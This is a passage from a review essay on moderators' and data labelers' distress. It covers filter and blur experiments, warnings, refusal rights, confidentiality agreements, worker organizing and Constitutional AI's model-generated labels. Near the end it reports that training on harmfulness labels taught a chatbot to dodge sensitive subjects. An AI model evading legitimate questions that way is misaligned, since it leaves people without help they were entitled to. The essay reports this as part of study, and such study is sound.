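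The two halves would differ in the posts they read as well as in their distress, so a second random assignment would have to separate those effects. Within each half, randomly chosen labelers would get support that might ease distress without changing what they read, such as group sessions in which nobody discusses how to label. If the support reduced distress and also changed their labels, distress would be the likely cause. If the labels changed only with the mix of posts, habituation without distress would be a more likely cause. Short questionnaires would have to measure general distress, numbness and moral distress separately.

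To test whether moral distress changes the labels, the researchers could first ask labelers which rules they consider wrong. They could then randomly assign each labeler to apply either a rule they oppose or one they accept, and see whether their labels on unrelated posts change. The researchers should also pay people who quit to label the remaining test posts at home, if they are willing. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether the labels changed because people judged posts differently or because some people left.

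With 100 people in each half, and flag rates that typically vary by about 15 points between people, the study would have a good chance of detecting a difference of around 6 points, which is about the gap between the most different layouts in Kern and colleagues' experiment. To see whether the difference affected the trained models, the researchers would train several classifiers for each half, each on labels from a different set of people. They could then measure how much classifiers differ even when their labelers come from the same half.

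Before running the larger study, a company could try a much cheaper check proposed by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk. It would search its existing records for labels that drift as people see more sensitive material, after accounting for changes in topic, guidelines and model version. The records couldn't prove that distress caused any drift, but stable labels would make the larger study much less urgent.

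## Experiments on blurring, greyscale and other protective measures

If distress makes labels worse as well as making people ill, companies have two reasons to reduce it. The cheapest way is to change the material before anyone sees it. Facebook lets its moderators blur images or view them in greyscale, and the 2020 settlement made black-and-white video the default for many moderators. Researchers have tested these filters and several other measures, and most did little or nothing to improve people's mood.

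### Why hiding detail might help

Color attracts attention and makes images more emotionally arousing. People associate red, the color of blood, with negative feelings in particular. A greyscale filter should therefore weaken the reaction to a violent photograph. A blur should also weaken it by hiding the wounds, weapons and facial expressions that make the photograph upsetting. Viewers have rated filtered photographs of surgery as less repulsive than the originals, but they saw both versions and could guess which answer the researchers hoped for.

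On the other hand, viewers may imagine what they can't see. A blurred person on the ground may be asleep, but a moderator who expects the worst may picture a corpse. In greyscale, any dark puddle could be blood. Imagined details can come to feel real, and the effort of imagining them may connect the image to more of the viewer's memories, so more things bring it back later. Blurring could then increase intrusions.

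### Google's moderators and adjustable blur

*Testing Stylistic Interventions to Reduce Emotional Impact of Content Moderation Workers* (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, 2019) reports a trial at Google, where both researchers worked. Moderators reviewed their usual images for two weeks, then reviewed images in greyscale (76 people) or with a blur (37 people) for two more. They could switch back to the original colors, or remove the blur by moving the mouse over the image. After each period they rated their positive and negative feelings on a standard questionnaire, the PANAS.

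Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur, which moderators found frustrating. The study found no change in negative feelings with either filter, but the groups were too small to detect a slight one. The moderators also knew the filters were new and could guess their purpose. They were compared with their own previous fortnight, so a quieter queue in the second fortnight could have produced the same improvement. Still, this is the only one of these filter experiments that tested people doing their real job.

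In *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, Das, Dang and Lease (2020) tested whether people do better if they control how much an image is blurred. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort images as sexual, graphic or safe. Some workers saw the originals, and others saw a medium or strong blur that they couldn't remove. The rest started with a strong blur and could reduce it with a slider, click to uncover small areas permanently, or move the mouse over a small area to uncover it for a moment.

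| Design | Accuracy compared with no blur | Workers who said such work would drain them emotionally |
|---|---|---|
| No blur | | 40% |
| Medium blur, fixed | 12 points lower | 30% |
| Strong blur, fixed | 27 points lower | 19% |
| Slider | 5 points lower, not significant | 36% |
| Click to uncover | 2 points lower, not significant | 51% |
| Mouse-over to uncover | About the same | 18% |

Speed did not differ significantly between the designs. Das and colleagues recommend the mouse-over design, which kept accuracy high and made the work seem less exhausting. Unlike Google's version, it uncovers only a small area at a time, which may be why these workers didn't complain about it. Clicking to uncover seems to have been worse than no protection, probably because it took so many clicks.

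The benefits are less certain than they appear in the table. Each worker judged only nine images, three of them graphic, and then guessed how it would feel to do this work as a job. Judging from the percentages, only 30 to 38 people used each design. The slider raised positive feelings, but no design significantly changed negative ones. With six designs and so many outcomes, one or two significant differences could easily be due to chance.

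### 309 people and a random filter

Psychologists at Flinders University and the University of Adelaide in Australia ran a larger and better controlled test. They recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk in 2023 and randomly assigned them to see images unmodified (103 people), in greyscale (104) or blurred (102). Only 24 of the 309 reported any moderation experience. The researchers didn't tell participants that a filter might protect them, so expecting a benefit was less likely to affect the results than in the Google trial.

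All participants first learned rules modeled on Facebook's and then judged the same 32 images. Of these, 24 were disturbing, including pictures of dead bodies, torture and cruelty to animals. The researchers had adjusted the blur in advance so that people could still tell what each picture showed. Participants rated their mood and anxiety before and after the task. They then read neutral science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came to mind.

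The task increased negative feelings and anxiety and reduced positive feelings in all three groups, and the filters made no significant difference to these changes. The filters also didn't make intrusions less vivid, distressing or unwanted.

A non-significant result may just mean that a study was too small, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. For negative feelings, the data were about 20 times as likely if the filters had no effect as if they had one. The figure was about 17 for positive feelings and 25 for anxiety, which is strong evidence against a large effect. These figures depend on how large an effect a working filter is assumed to have, and the researchers used the software's default. The filters could still have a very small benefit.

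For intrusions, the Bayes factor was about 10 in favor of no difference, but the estimates were imprecise. People who saw blurred images had 42 percent more intrusions than those who saw the originals, though the data are compatible with anything from 6 percent fewer to about twice as many. For greyscale, the range is 25 percent fewer to 69 percent more. So this experiment can't rule out that greyscale prevents some intrusions or that blur causes some.

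The researchers suspect that people imagined the missing details. Those who saw blurred images reported making "a lot" of effort to imagine the details, and those who saw greyscale images reported making "some" effort to imagine the colors. These answers are consistent with the researchers' suspicion but don't establish it, because the two groups answered different questions and the researchers didn't vary how much people imagined.

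Accuracy was nearly identical across the groups, at about 13.5 correct answers on the 14 images that most clearly broke the rules. However, the researchers had already excluded anyone who missed more than three of these images or wrongly flagged a harmless one. If blur had caused such mistakes, the exclusions would have hidden some of them. This result therefore does not refute Das and colleagues' finding that a strong fixed blur reduces accuracy.

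### What people choose

Working moderators may be able to choose whether to use a filter, so in 2024 the same researchers gave 365 people that choice. Seventy percent chose the unmodified images, 16 percent greyscale and 14 percent blur. Half of those who chose unmodified images said they wanted to judge them accurately. If a company offers filters but punishes mistakes, few people may use the filters.

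Again, people who chose a filter did not do significantly better. Their anxiety rose as much as other people's, and they had almost as many intrusions (8.8 on average, against 9.2), which they rated as more distressing. Their negative feelings rose slightly less, and the evidence for no difference on this measure was weak (a Bayes factor of about 2.4).

These results are harder to interpret than those of the first experiment, because people who chose a filter were probably more sensitive to begin with. That may be why their intrusions distressed them more, and they might have felt even worse without the filters. The first experiment makes it less likely that the filters helped, since they did nothing for people who got them at random, but it didn't examine sensitive people separately.

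Most people who chose greyscale, and half of those who chose blur, said it made the task less upsetting, but there was little evidence of this in their scores. A company that asks moderators whether they like its filters could therefore get positive answers about filters that do little to reduce distress.

### Imagined bulletproof glass

Some guides for journalists recommend imagining bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen, and Pendse and colleagues say the technique might help red-teamers. *No Evidence of Protection* (McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 202 Mechanical Turk workers, using a similar set of 32 images. One hundred of them, chosen at random, described what the glass would look like in front of their own screen, imagined it during the task and received three reminders.

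Anxiety, on a scale from 6 to 24, rose from 9.4 to 14.2 in the group that imagined the glass and from 9.1 to 14.3 in the group that didn't. Positive and negative feelings changed by similar amounts in both groups, and the number of intrusions was about the same, at 9.4 and 9.9. The glass was supposed to make the images feel further away, but people who imagined it felt no more distant from them. One participant already felt safe because the images were on a computer.

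The one favorable result, which is not in the abstract, was that intrusions were less vivid in the glass group (4.8 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale), less unwanted and less intrusive. McDonough and colleagues tested eight qualities of the intrusions, and the differences in vividness and unwantedness are large enough to remain significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

But only people who had at least one intrusion could rate them. The published statistics imply that 80 of the 100 people in the glass group did, compared with 68 of the 102 in the other group. If the extra people in the glass group had only faint intrusions, they would have lowered the group's average rating even if the glass helped nobody. The favorable result is therefore weak, and McDonough and colleagues advise against recommending the technique.

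Anxiety rose by 6.2 points among the 40 people who thought the glass had helped them, and by 3.7 points among the other 60. More sensitive people may have been both more upset and more inclined to think the glass had helped, much like the people who chose a filter.

### Pleasant pictures and videos

Another measure is to add something pleasant without changing the disturbing material. Cook, Cai and Wohn (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, tried this with 387 Mechanical Turk workers, 98 percent of whom had worked or volunteered as moderators. The workers spent about 45 minutes judging racist, sexist or threatening posts, with a 30-second break after every 20 posts. During the breaks they saw the words "Take a break!" alone, with a picture of a baby animal, or with a picture of a beautiful landscape.

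The pictures did not reduce stress. Among people with more than two years' experience, those who saw pictures reported more fatigue and emotional distress than those who saw only the words. The gap in distress was fairly large, at 0.64 standard deviations for animals and 0.77 for landscapes. The pictures did not affect less experienced people. Cook and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the pictures reminded experienced moderators of the innocence they were trying to protect, or that an empty break is more restful than one with something to look at.

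It is also possible that the kitten pictures had no effect. A mistake in the survey prevented true random assignment, so participants clicked one of three numbered links instead. Cook and colleagues measured fatigue and distress only at the end, so the groups may have differed from the start. Because of these flaws, the study isn't strong evidence that the pictures do harm, though it is still a reason not to assume they help.

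*Exploring Intervention Techniques to Alleviate Negative Emotions during Video Content Moderation Tasks* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result from pleasant videos. The researchers showed 280 Mechanical Turk workers ten clips of car crashes, each 10 to 15 seconds long and without visible injuries. The workers answered three questions about each clip, such as how many cars were involved. One group of 40 saw the clips unaltered, and the other six groups of 40 each tried a different technique.

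| Technique | Negative emotions that rose significantly, out of 10 | Correct answers, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 22.4 |
| Blur | 5 | 18.0 |
| Greyscale | 6 | 21.1 |
| Motivational text | 9 | 22.5 |
| Motivational videos | 6 | 22.9 |
| Pleasant videos between the crashes | 1 | 21.1 |
| Cartoon filter | 0 | 13.2 |

Lee and colleagues conclude that pleasant videos and the cartoon filter reduce negative emotions. Their test doesn't quite support this, because they compared each group's feelings before and after the task but never compared the groups with each other. An emotion could rise by nearly the same amount in two groups yet reach significance in only one. They also set a stricter significance threshold because they were testing twenty emotions, but then counted results that didn't meet it. The pattern for these two techniques is striking enough to justify a proper test, but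 it isn't yet good evidence that they work.

Workers using the cartoon filter also answered only 44 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 75 percent without it. In a later three-day study, the cartoon group was as accurate as the group with no filter, but each group had just three people. The filters left the sound unchanged, and two participants in another small study by the same team mentioned crying babies. One found the cries shocking, and the other was still frightened after the picture had changed.

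Workers' negative emotions rose despite the motivational messages, which said that their answers would help prevent accidents. Specific feedback about users they had helped might work better, since such feedback was associated with lower distress in Spence and colleagues' survey of moderators.

### Resilience training

In 2022 Steiger and colleagues reported on a three-month workplace program meant to make moderators more resilient. According to McDonough and colleagues, moderators had about as much burnout and secondary trauma after the program as before. Their resilience and the satisfaction they took from helping others fell slightly but stayed in the normal range.

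A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish a program that did nothing from one that prevented a decline. Stable scores are discouraging for a program meant to build resilience, but they would be a success if three months of moderation would otherwise have left people worse off.

### Softened hate speech

Most of these filters don't help people who label text, so Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *HateBuffer*, built a tool that softens the words themselves. It covers the name of the group under attack and uses a language model to replace offensive phrases with milder ones. In one example, a comment blames women for Korea's "downfall", and the tool changes "downfall" to "embarrassing moment".

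Researchers divided 80 people, 11 of whom had been moderators, into four groups. Each person decided whether to delete or keep each of 100 Korean news comments, half of them hateful. One group read the original comments, one read them with targets hidden, and one read them with phrases softened. The last group read them with both changes and could click to see the original words.

| Group | Severity of hateful comments, from 1 to 5 | Fall in mood score (scale from −24 to 24) | Accuracy | Minutes taken |
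|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 3.94 | 10.1 | 79% | 18.1 |
| Targets hidden | 3.56 | 8.0 | 75% | 18.1 |
| Phrases softened | 3.66 | 10.2 | 80% | 26.1 |
| Both, with originals on request | 3.58 | 10.7 | 79% | 25.2 |

The altered comments seemed less hateful, but people's mood and fatigue were no better afterward. With only 20 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, though readers of two of the three altered versions had slightly worse mood scores than readers of the original text. As with the filters, people's opinions were more favorable than their scores. Three quarters of those who read softened phrases thought the softening had protected their well-being.

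Park and colleagues offer several explanations. People who read softened phrases spent about 40 percent longer with the comments. They also had to work out what the writer had really said, which is tiring and much like imagining the details of a blurred photograph. The whole task took less than half an hour on average, which was perhaps too short for any protection to show. Because of the extra reading time, moderators with a quota would have to rush or work longer unless their company lowered it.

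Another possible benefit came up in interviews. Some participants had worried that reading hateful comments would change their own opinions. One said of the unaltered comments she had read during recruitment, "I might start to think like the people who wrote them", but she was less worried after using the tool. Nobody measured participants' opinions, so this is only an impression.

Softening could also affect what an AI system learns. Average accuracy hardly changed, but hiding the target can hide a slur, since the name a writer uses for a group may itself be the insult. Some participants kept comments because the slur was hidden and later wanted to delete them. Another deleted a comment after imagining the worst version of a softened phrase. Severity ratings are a bigger problem. If a labeler rates a softened comment and the company attaches that rating to the original, the classifier will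 learn to treat the original as milder than people find it. Labelers would need to see the original before rating severity, which removes much of the protection.

### One session and months of work

Most of these experiments were much shorter and milder than a moderator's job.

| Measure and source | Participants | Exposure | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale or blur (Karunakaran and Ramakrishan) | 76 and 37 Google moderators | Two weeks with a filter | Positive feelings rose with greyscale and fell with blur |
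| Adjustable blur (Das and colleagues) | About 200 online workers | 9 images | Less expected exhaustion with mouse-over |
| Greyscale or blur (Australian experiments) | 309 and 365 online workers | 32 images | No clear benefit |
| Imagined glass (McDonough and colleagues) | 202 online workers | 32 images | No change in mood or number of intrusions |
| Pleasant pictures (Cook and colleagues) | 387 online workers, nearly all with moderation experience | About 45 minutes | No benefit, possible harm to the experienced |
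| Six techniques for video (Lee and colleagues) | 280 online workers | 10 short clips | Two techniques promising, groups not compared |
| Softened text (Park and colleagues) | 80 people in South Korea | 100 comments | Comments seemed milder, mood no better |
| Resilience program (Steiger and colleagues) | Moderators | Three months | Burnout and secondary trauma stable |

A moderator may judge 700 to 2,000 items a day, so 32 images are less than a twentieth of a day's work. Moderators often have under 30 seconds for each item and an accuracy target of around 98 percent. They also see videos and child abuse material, which researchers can't show to volunteers. Fourteen working moderators said the Australian simulation resembled their job, but only the decisions are similar, not the amount or severity of what they see.

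A null result from one session therefore doesn't show what happens over months. A filter that makes each image slightly less distressing could matter after 100,000 images, even if no experiment with 32 could detect the effect. The filter could also stop mattering as moderators get used to the material, or the effort of seeing through a blur could wear them down. Most of these researchers measured distress or intrusions within minutes of the task, but whether a moderator becomes ill depends on whether the images still come back weeks later.

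The favorable results have the same limits, so companies have no good evidence that any of these measures protects their staff. Keeping optional filters makes sense because they cost little and some people like them. But a company shouldn't treat a filter as a reason to give someone more violent images.

Google's trial shows that a better test is possible. A company could give a random half of its moderators an adjustable blur for three months and have all of them keep a short daily record of intrusions. Hidden test items would show whether accuracy fell. Mouse-over would be the best design to start with, because it protected accuracy and lets people decide image by image.

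None of the researchers measured moral distress, and their experiments gave people little reason to feel it. Das and colleagues asked workers to use their own judgment about what belonged on Facebook. The Australian participants applied Facebook's rules, and some of the images were open to dispute, but the researchers didn't ask them whether they thought any rule was wrong. A filter would not help Dina, the invented labeler, with the suicide rule she objected to. A blur could even cause moral distress if a moderator believed it made her miss children in danger and her managers wouldn't let her turn it off.

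## Warnings, refusal rights and worker influence over the rules

On crowdsourcing sites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, a task designer at a company or university usually assigns the disturbing material and writes the title, the instructions and any warning. Workers decide whether to accept the task based on what the designer chose to tell them.

### What task designers disclose

In *Locating Risk*, Qian, Shaw and colleagues (2025) interviewed 23 task designers, 16 from industry and seven from universities. All but one were in the United States, and most had posted tasks involving hate speech or stereotypes.

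The designers did not share a way of judging whether a task could hurt someone. One assumed that crowdworkers spend so much time online that nothing would surprise them. Another reviewed the material with colleagues to agree on how much was acceptable, and a third considered what share of it was negative. Some became more careful only after workers complained. One designer recalled being astonished when a worker said a task had given him PTSD.

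But complaints are an unreliable way to find out. One designer stopped asking for feedback, believing that workers exaggerated. Another pointed out that the site's feedback form came at the end of the task, so workers who found the task too upsetting to finish never saw the form. A third designer avoided this problem with a pop-up that asked for feedback when a worker tried to leave.

The warnings varied just as much. One designer thought an honest description of the task was enough, and another put keywords such as "toxicity" in the listing. A third told workers there might be "sensitive or controversial material", a phrase broad enough to cover both tax policy and torture. Others named hate speech or warned that the task could cause fear and depression.

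Some designers were vague on purpose because they worried that workers who knew a study was about discrimination would start to see it everywhere. One described a study of people's concerns about sensitive topics as a study of opinions about a computer system. This worry makes sense when researchers want a spontaneous reaction, but much less so for ordinary labeling. Labelers have to read a definition of hate speech before they start, so a warning that the task contains hate speech only tells them what they would learn anyway.

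Other warnings were missing because nobody insisted on them. One designer's company had guidelines on informing workers but no penalty for breaking them. All the academics said their ethics boards had exempted their research from the stricter rules for studies of people. Only one designer described a company department that checked every task before it went online.

Warnings may even improve the data. One designer noticed more short, vague answers after failing to warn people properly. Qian and colleagues argue that designers don't have to choose between warnings and good data, but their only evidence is the designers' impressions. The designers may also have overstated how careful they are, and few worked on the huge labeling projects that supply the largest AI companies.

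Zhang and colleagues found in *AURA*, their study of moderators, labelers and red-teamers, that workers also complain that people misunderstand the job. The other problems they identified were inadequate tools and performance measures, failures of workplace support, and poor career prospects. Their recommendations cover four areas (recruitment, tools, wellness support that adapts to the worker, and retention), and a say over the rules isn't one of them. The 67 people they surveyed were also fairly secure, since 78 percent were full-time employees and the researchers reached many of them through their companies. Freelancers paid by the task might have cared most about being paid for work they refuse.

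### One task in a better process

Suppose a company needs labels for 60 conversations in which users tell a chatbot that they have cut themselves. Under the company's guideline, any reply with medical instructions is unacceptable. Dina, a labeler, thinks the chatbot should tell a bleeding user how to stop the bleeding. She faces both disturbing material and a rule she considers wrong.

| Step | Source of distress | Who uses it | Evidence of an effect |
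|---|---|---|---|
| Specific warning before she accepts | Exposure | Some task designers | Designers' impressions |
| Refusal without loss of pay or rating | Exposure, participation, constraint | Some designers, in part | No direct test |
| Limit on daily exposure | Exposure | Some employers of moderators | Surveys, with mixed results |
| A way to contest the guideline | Constraint | Some small research projects | No direct test |
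| A reasoned reply from its author | Constraint | No clear example among commercial labelers | No direct test |
| Confidentiality terms that allow therapy and complaints | Isolation after any of the three | Mostly a demand so far | Interviews about the harm of strict terms |

The warning would tell Dina that the conversations are about self-harm, that a third describe wounds in detail, and that there are no images. Its main use is to let her decline the work. It may do little to make the material easier to read, since research on trigger warnings for the general public has mostly found that they make people more anxious beforehand and no less upset afterward.

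Workers have to be able to afford to refuse. One designer in Qian and colleagues' study let workers withdraw without penalty before they started. Another told workers they could quit at any time without consequences, but they lost their pay if they did. UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 workers in six countries for *The People Behind the Screens*. Two moderators said they could switch off the worst material, but when they did, they often received few or no tasks, the system counted them as inactive, and they earned nothing. A company that sincerely offers workers the right to refuse would pay Dina for the conversations she had finished and give her other work at the same rate.

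If she accepts, a daily limit applies. UNI Global Union proposes at most one hour a day and five hours a week of the most disturbing material. This is far below what the Seattle moderators saw, but the surveys don't show that one hour is safe. If the harm comes from seeing such material every day, as Spence and DeMarco's results may suggest, one hour every day could be worse than five hours on a single day. Nobody has compared the two schedules, and a company could do so without showing anyone more material than they see now.

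Dina then reaches a reply that tells a user to press a clean cloth on the wound. She marks it unacceptable, as the guideline requires, but ticks a second box to say she thinks the guideline is wrong here and adds a sentence explaining why. Her accuracy score depends only on the first answer, so she can object without being marked as careless.

The objection has to reach someone who can change the rule. According to UNI Global Union, technology companies largely determine the policies and performance targets even when an outsourcing firm employs the moderators, so Dina's supervisor may have no power over the rule. A policy writer at the technology company would read the objections grouped by rule and answer each group within, say, two weeks. She might explain that doctors had advised against letting the chatbot give advice on wounds it can't see, or she might allow basic first-aid advice and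 ask for new labels on the affected replies.

The company could help Dina by changing the rule or by explaining it. Changing the rule removes the constraint. An explanation may persuade her that she was wrong, but if it doesn't, she still has to apply a rule she believes will hurt people. A reply that is plainly a formality could make things worse, because she would know that the company had heard her and done nothing.

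AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026) quotes a former worker called Vivian, who said that disagreeing with automated quality checks could affect bonuses, shifts and job security. Aman, a moderator from Tigray in Ethiopia, had to judge posts about the war there. The system flagged ambiguous posts, some of which could have been either news or hate speech, and he had to decide quickly. He said this hurt the moderators' ratings and bonuses. These are confidential testimonies, and the article doesn't report how common such penalties are. Aman probably knew more about the war than the people who wrote the rules, and a company can lose that knowledge when it gives moderators no time to explain.

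### Confidentiality agreements

After her shift, Dina might want to talk to a therapist about the wounds or to a union about the rule, but many data workers believe they aren't allowed to.

Equidem, a human rights organization, interviewed 113 labelers and moderators in Colombia, Ghana, Kenya and the Philippines for *Scroll. Click. Suffer* (2025). The interviews took place between August and October 2024, according to the summary in Altiorem's *The hidden human cost of content moderation and data labelling*. Forty-two interviewees worked at outsourcing firms used by Meta, 24 at firms used by ByteDance and 17 at firms used by OpenAI. Equidem gave all the interviewees pseudonyms.

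Onyango, a Kenyan labeler, said he couldn't tell his family anything because of his non-disclosure agreement: "I have kept everything bottled inside of me." He is quoted in *How NDAs Became the AI Industry’s Tool for Surveillance and Silence* (Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, 2025), written by Equidem's head of research and a collaborator. A Colombian moderator quoted in Jacobin's *The Hidden Human Cost of AI Moderation* had nightmares but feared that describing the material in therapy would break their own agreement.

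Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee write that confidentiality agreements bar workers from speaking even to therapists, but don't quote a clause that does so. Some workers may keep quiet because they misunderstand what they signed. A company could help them with one clear paragraph on what they may discuss and with whom.

In Colombia, 75 of the 105 workers Equidem approached declined to talk, as did 68 of 110 in Kenya. Local organizers and union leaders blamed the agreements. This is plausible, but the workers themselves didn't say it, and some may have been busy or distrusted the interviewers. With so many refusals, the interviews can't show how common any problem is.

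The counts of harm are also hard to interpret. Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee report over 60 cases of severe psychological harm and "another 76 workers" with physical symptoms. These can't all be different people, because only 113 were interviewed. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes the same research as finding 60 incidents of psychological harm among 76 workers, and one person could account for several incidents. The figures support the claim that many of these workers described serious harm, but they don't measure moral distress or the rate of PTSD or depression.

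The conditions they described would make any right to refuse hard to use. According to Altiorem, bonuses could make up 70 percent of a worker's pay, and some supervisors threatened people who took more than 90 minutes of well-being breaks a week. Equidem wants companies to suspend gag clauses and cap bonuses at 25 percent of pay. Meta replied that its contractors must provide trained support on site around the clock, and OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

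### What workers' organizations want and what they have won

Ten data workers in Kenya formed a collective in late 2023 and turned it into the Data Labelers Association in early 2025, after finding it difficult to register a union. Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association* reports that 339 people joined in the first week. According to Arets's *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*, the association had 800 members within months, and most keep their membership secret for fear of reprisals.

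The association wants better pay and benefits, mental health services and an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. It has been working with Kenyan ministries to draft a code of conduct for employers, which would include sick leave and maternity leave. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, told Arets that the data labeling company CloudFactory was already willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses, but Kanyugi did not report a signed agreement.

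Moderators from nine countries launched the Global Trade Union Alliance of Content Moderators in Nairobi on April 30, 2025, according to UNI Global Union's *Content moderators launch first-ever global alliance* (2025). The alliance has eight demands, which it calls protocols. Besides the exposure limit, it wants companies to:

- let moderators leave a distressing queue without penalty
- drop quotas for the most disturbing material
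- pay for therapists who are independent of management, and continue support for two years after a contract ends
- exclude health, safety and working conditions from non-disclosure agreements
- accept elected health and safety committees and bargain with unions

Its protocols also cover training, stable contracts and protection for migrants.

Neither organization's published demands include a say over what counts as harmful. The alliance wants workers to be able to appeal automated decisions, but only about pay, promotion and dismissal. This may be because people who can't pay their rent have more urgent problems than a badly written guideline. Workers might also be less troubled by disagreement with the rules than by how companies treat them, which would fit what Okinyi and Mathenge said about the OpenAI project. Or unions may be asking for what unions usually negotiate. A company could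 meet all of these demands without addressing Dina's objection.

Teleperformance, a large outsourcing firm, promised in 2022 not to oppose unions, and its moderators in Colombia have since secured a collective agreement, though UNI Global Union doesn't describe the terms. By contrast, Telus Digital dismissed moderators in Türkiye who tried to organize, according to press reports that the union cites. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that workers in Germany have set up works councils at TikTok, Majorel and Telus. German law gives these elected bodies a say over matters such as working hours and health protection, but generally not over a client's content rules. Dachwitz also describes a new international network, Data Workers United, which drew more than a hundred people to its first online meeting in November 2026.

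The closest thing to a legal right to refuse is in *Convention No. 193*, a treaty that the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, adopted on June 12, 2026. The treaty applies to people who work through digital platforms, including those who label data or moderate content online, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). Article 5 gives these workers the right to leave work without undue consequences if they reasonably believe it is an "imminent and serious danger to their life or health".

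This is a narrow right. A labeler with PTSD might be able to use it when a task brings back her symptoms, but Dina's 60 conversations probably wouldn't qualify, and her objection to the guideline certainly wouldn't. It is less clear whether the treaty covers people employed at an outsourcing firm's office. Garcia (2026) points out in *ILO adopts a convention setting standards for the gig economy* that countries must ratify the treaty and write it into their own laws before workers can rely on it.

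Kenyan lawmakers are considering an amendment that would recognize remote workers in outsourcing as employees, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). Gig workers there have asked parliament to change three clauses of the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, saying the clauses favor foreign investors, according to Kipruto's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*. The bill could shield companies from lawsuits, which would make employee status less valuable to workers.

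### Why employers resist

Exposure limits cost money. Suppose a company has 400 hours of the worst material to review each day. At four hours per person it needs 100 people, and at one hour it needs 400. The company has to train 300 more people and find everyone milder work for the rest of the day. A large platform can probably do that. An outsourcing firm whose only contract is for the worst queue can't, unless the client gives it other work. A one-hour cap would also expose four times as many people to the material, which is an improvement only if one hour a day does much less harm to a person than four.

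Companies also have good reasons for some secrecy. The conversations Dina reads may be private, and spammers would benefit from seeing a platform's detailed rules. But therapists and lawyers have their own duties of confidentiality, and a worker can complain about a quota without revealing anything about a user. UNI Global Union, like Shivakumar and Bhattacharjee, accepts agreements that protect proprietary information, so the dispute is over restrictions on sharing other information.

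A stronger objection is that labels need to be consistent. If labelers applied whichever rules they agreed with, the classifier would learn from inconsistent labels. That is a good reason to make Dina follow the guideline, but a poor reason to ignore her opinion of it, since what she writes in the second box doesn't change the label.

Deadlines are a harder obstacle. Some designers told Qian and colleagues that screening and detailed disclosure could shrink the pool of workers and delay a project. Answering objections also takes time. If 1,000 labelers each object once a week, nobody can write 1,000 thoughtful replies, though most of the objections will probably concern the same few rules. Labeling can continue while workers wait for a reply. But two weeks is a long time to wait when a rule may be hurting users now, so the company would need a faster way to handle objections to such rules.

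### Who labels what others refuse

If ten labelers share 1,000 disturbing items equally, each gets 100. If four refuse, the other six get about 167 each. Those who continue may be the least affected, or they may need the money most. A bonus for difficult material, like the one Sama paid, would shift more of the work to people who can't afford to turn it down.

Refusal could also change the labels. People who have hurt themselves might be the quickest to see that a reply is dangerous, and they may also be the most likely to refuse Dina's task. Two of the designers in Qian and colleagues' study had similar concerns. One avoided screening tools to include marginalized people, and the other deliberately kept people who were sensitive to the material because their reactions were the data. Both had a scientific reason, but their choices exposed workers whom a filter might have protected.

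Taking away the right to refuse doesn't solve this problem. Upset workers can still quit or type one-word answers, and then the company may not notice that it has lost their judgment. Managers can also concentrate the work on particular people. One moderator told UNI Global Union about a team leader who gave all the sexually explicit material to one person because that person seemed to be best at it.

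A company can allow refusal and still limit the skew. It can apply the daily limit to volunteers as well, and record how many people refuse each type of task without asking why. If people from one group refuse much more often, it can recruit more of them and give each a smaller share of those tasks. It can also offer those who refuse paid work reviewing the guideline, which means reading a few pages of rules and no conversations about self-harm.

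## Replacing human labelers with AI models

A company can avoid choosing which workers read the worst material by having a model label it instead. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot to be harmless without asking anyone to label its harmful replies. The researchers wrote a short list of principles, which they called a constitution, and had a model apply them.

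### How Constitutional AI works

The method starts with a chatbot trained only to be helpful, so it will help with almost anything. The researchers gave it prompts designed to produce harmful replies. In one example, a user wants to get into a neighbor's wifi and the chatbot recommends an app. The researchers then told the chatbot to list the ways its reply was harmful, and it wrote that hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy. When they told it to rewrite the reply, the new version advised against hacking.

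The researchers had the model criticize and rewrite its reply to each prompt four times, using one of 16 principles picked at random each time, and trained a second model on the rewritten replies. The criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, but the first rewrite usually removed most of the harm. Larger models did about as well when the researchers skipped the criticism and just asked for a rewrite.

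In the next stage, AI replaced the labelers. The newly trained model wrote two replies to each harmful prompt. A separate model then read the conversation, one principle and both replies, and chose between them. One principle asked which reply "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would be more likely to give. The researchers recorded the probability the model assigned to each reply, so a label might be 0.7 for the first and 0.3 for the second. They used these labels to train a preference model, which scores replies, and then trained the chatbot to write replies that score well.

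Crowdworkers judged the resulting chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels, but the comparison was unfair to the human labelers. They had been asked only which reply was more harmful, which rewarded chatbots for dodging sensitive subjects. In the final test, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer replies that explained an objection over replies that dodged the question. The chatbot trained on human labels had therefore learned a habit that counted against it in the test. New human labels made under the new instructions might have worked as well as the AI's labels.

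### What people still did

| Work | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts for the first stage | 42,496 | 140,335 |
| Extra harmful prompts for the final training | 0 | 491,142 |
| Comparisons for harmlessness | 0 | 182,831 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 | 0 |
| Comparisons to test the finished chatbots | 18,409 | 0 |

The automation spared people about 3,000 hours of unpleasant reading, assuming a minute for each of the 182,831 harmlessness comparisons. When a company changes a rule, a model can also redo the labels, so nobody has to reread the conversations about suicide.

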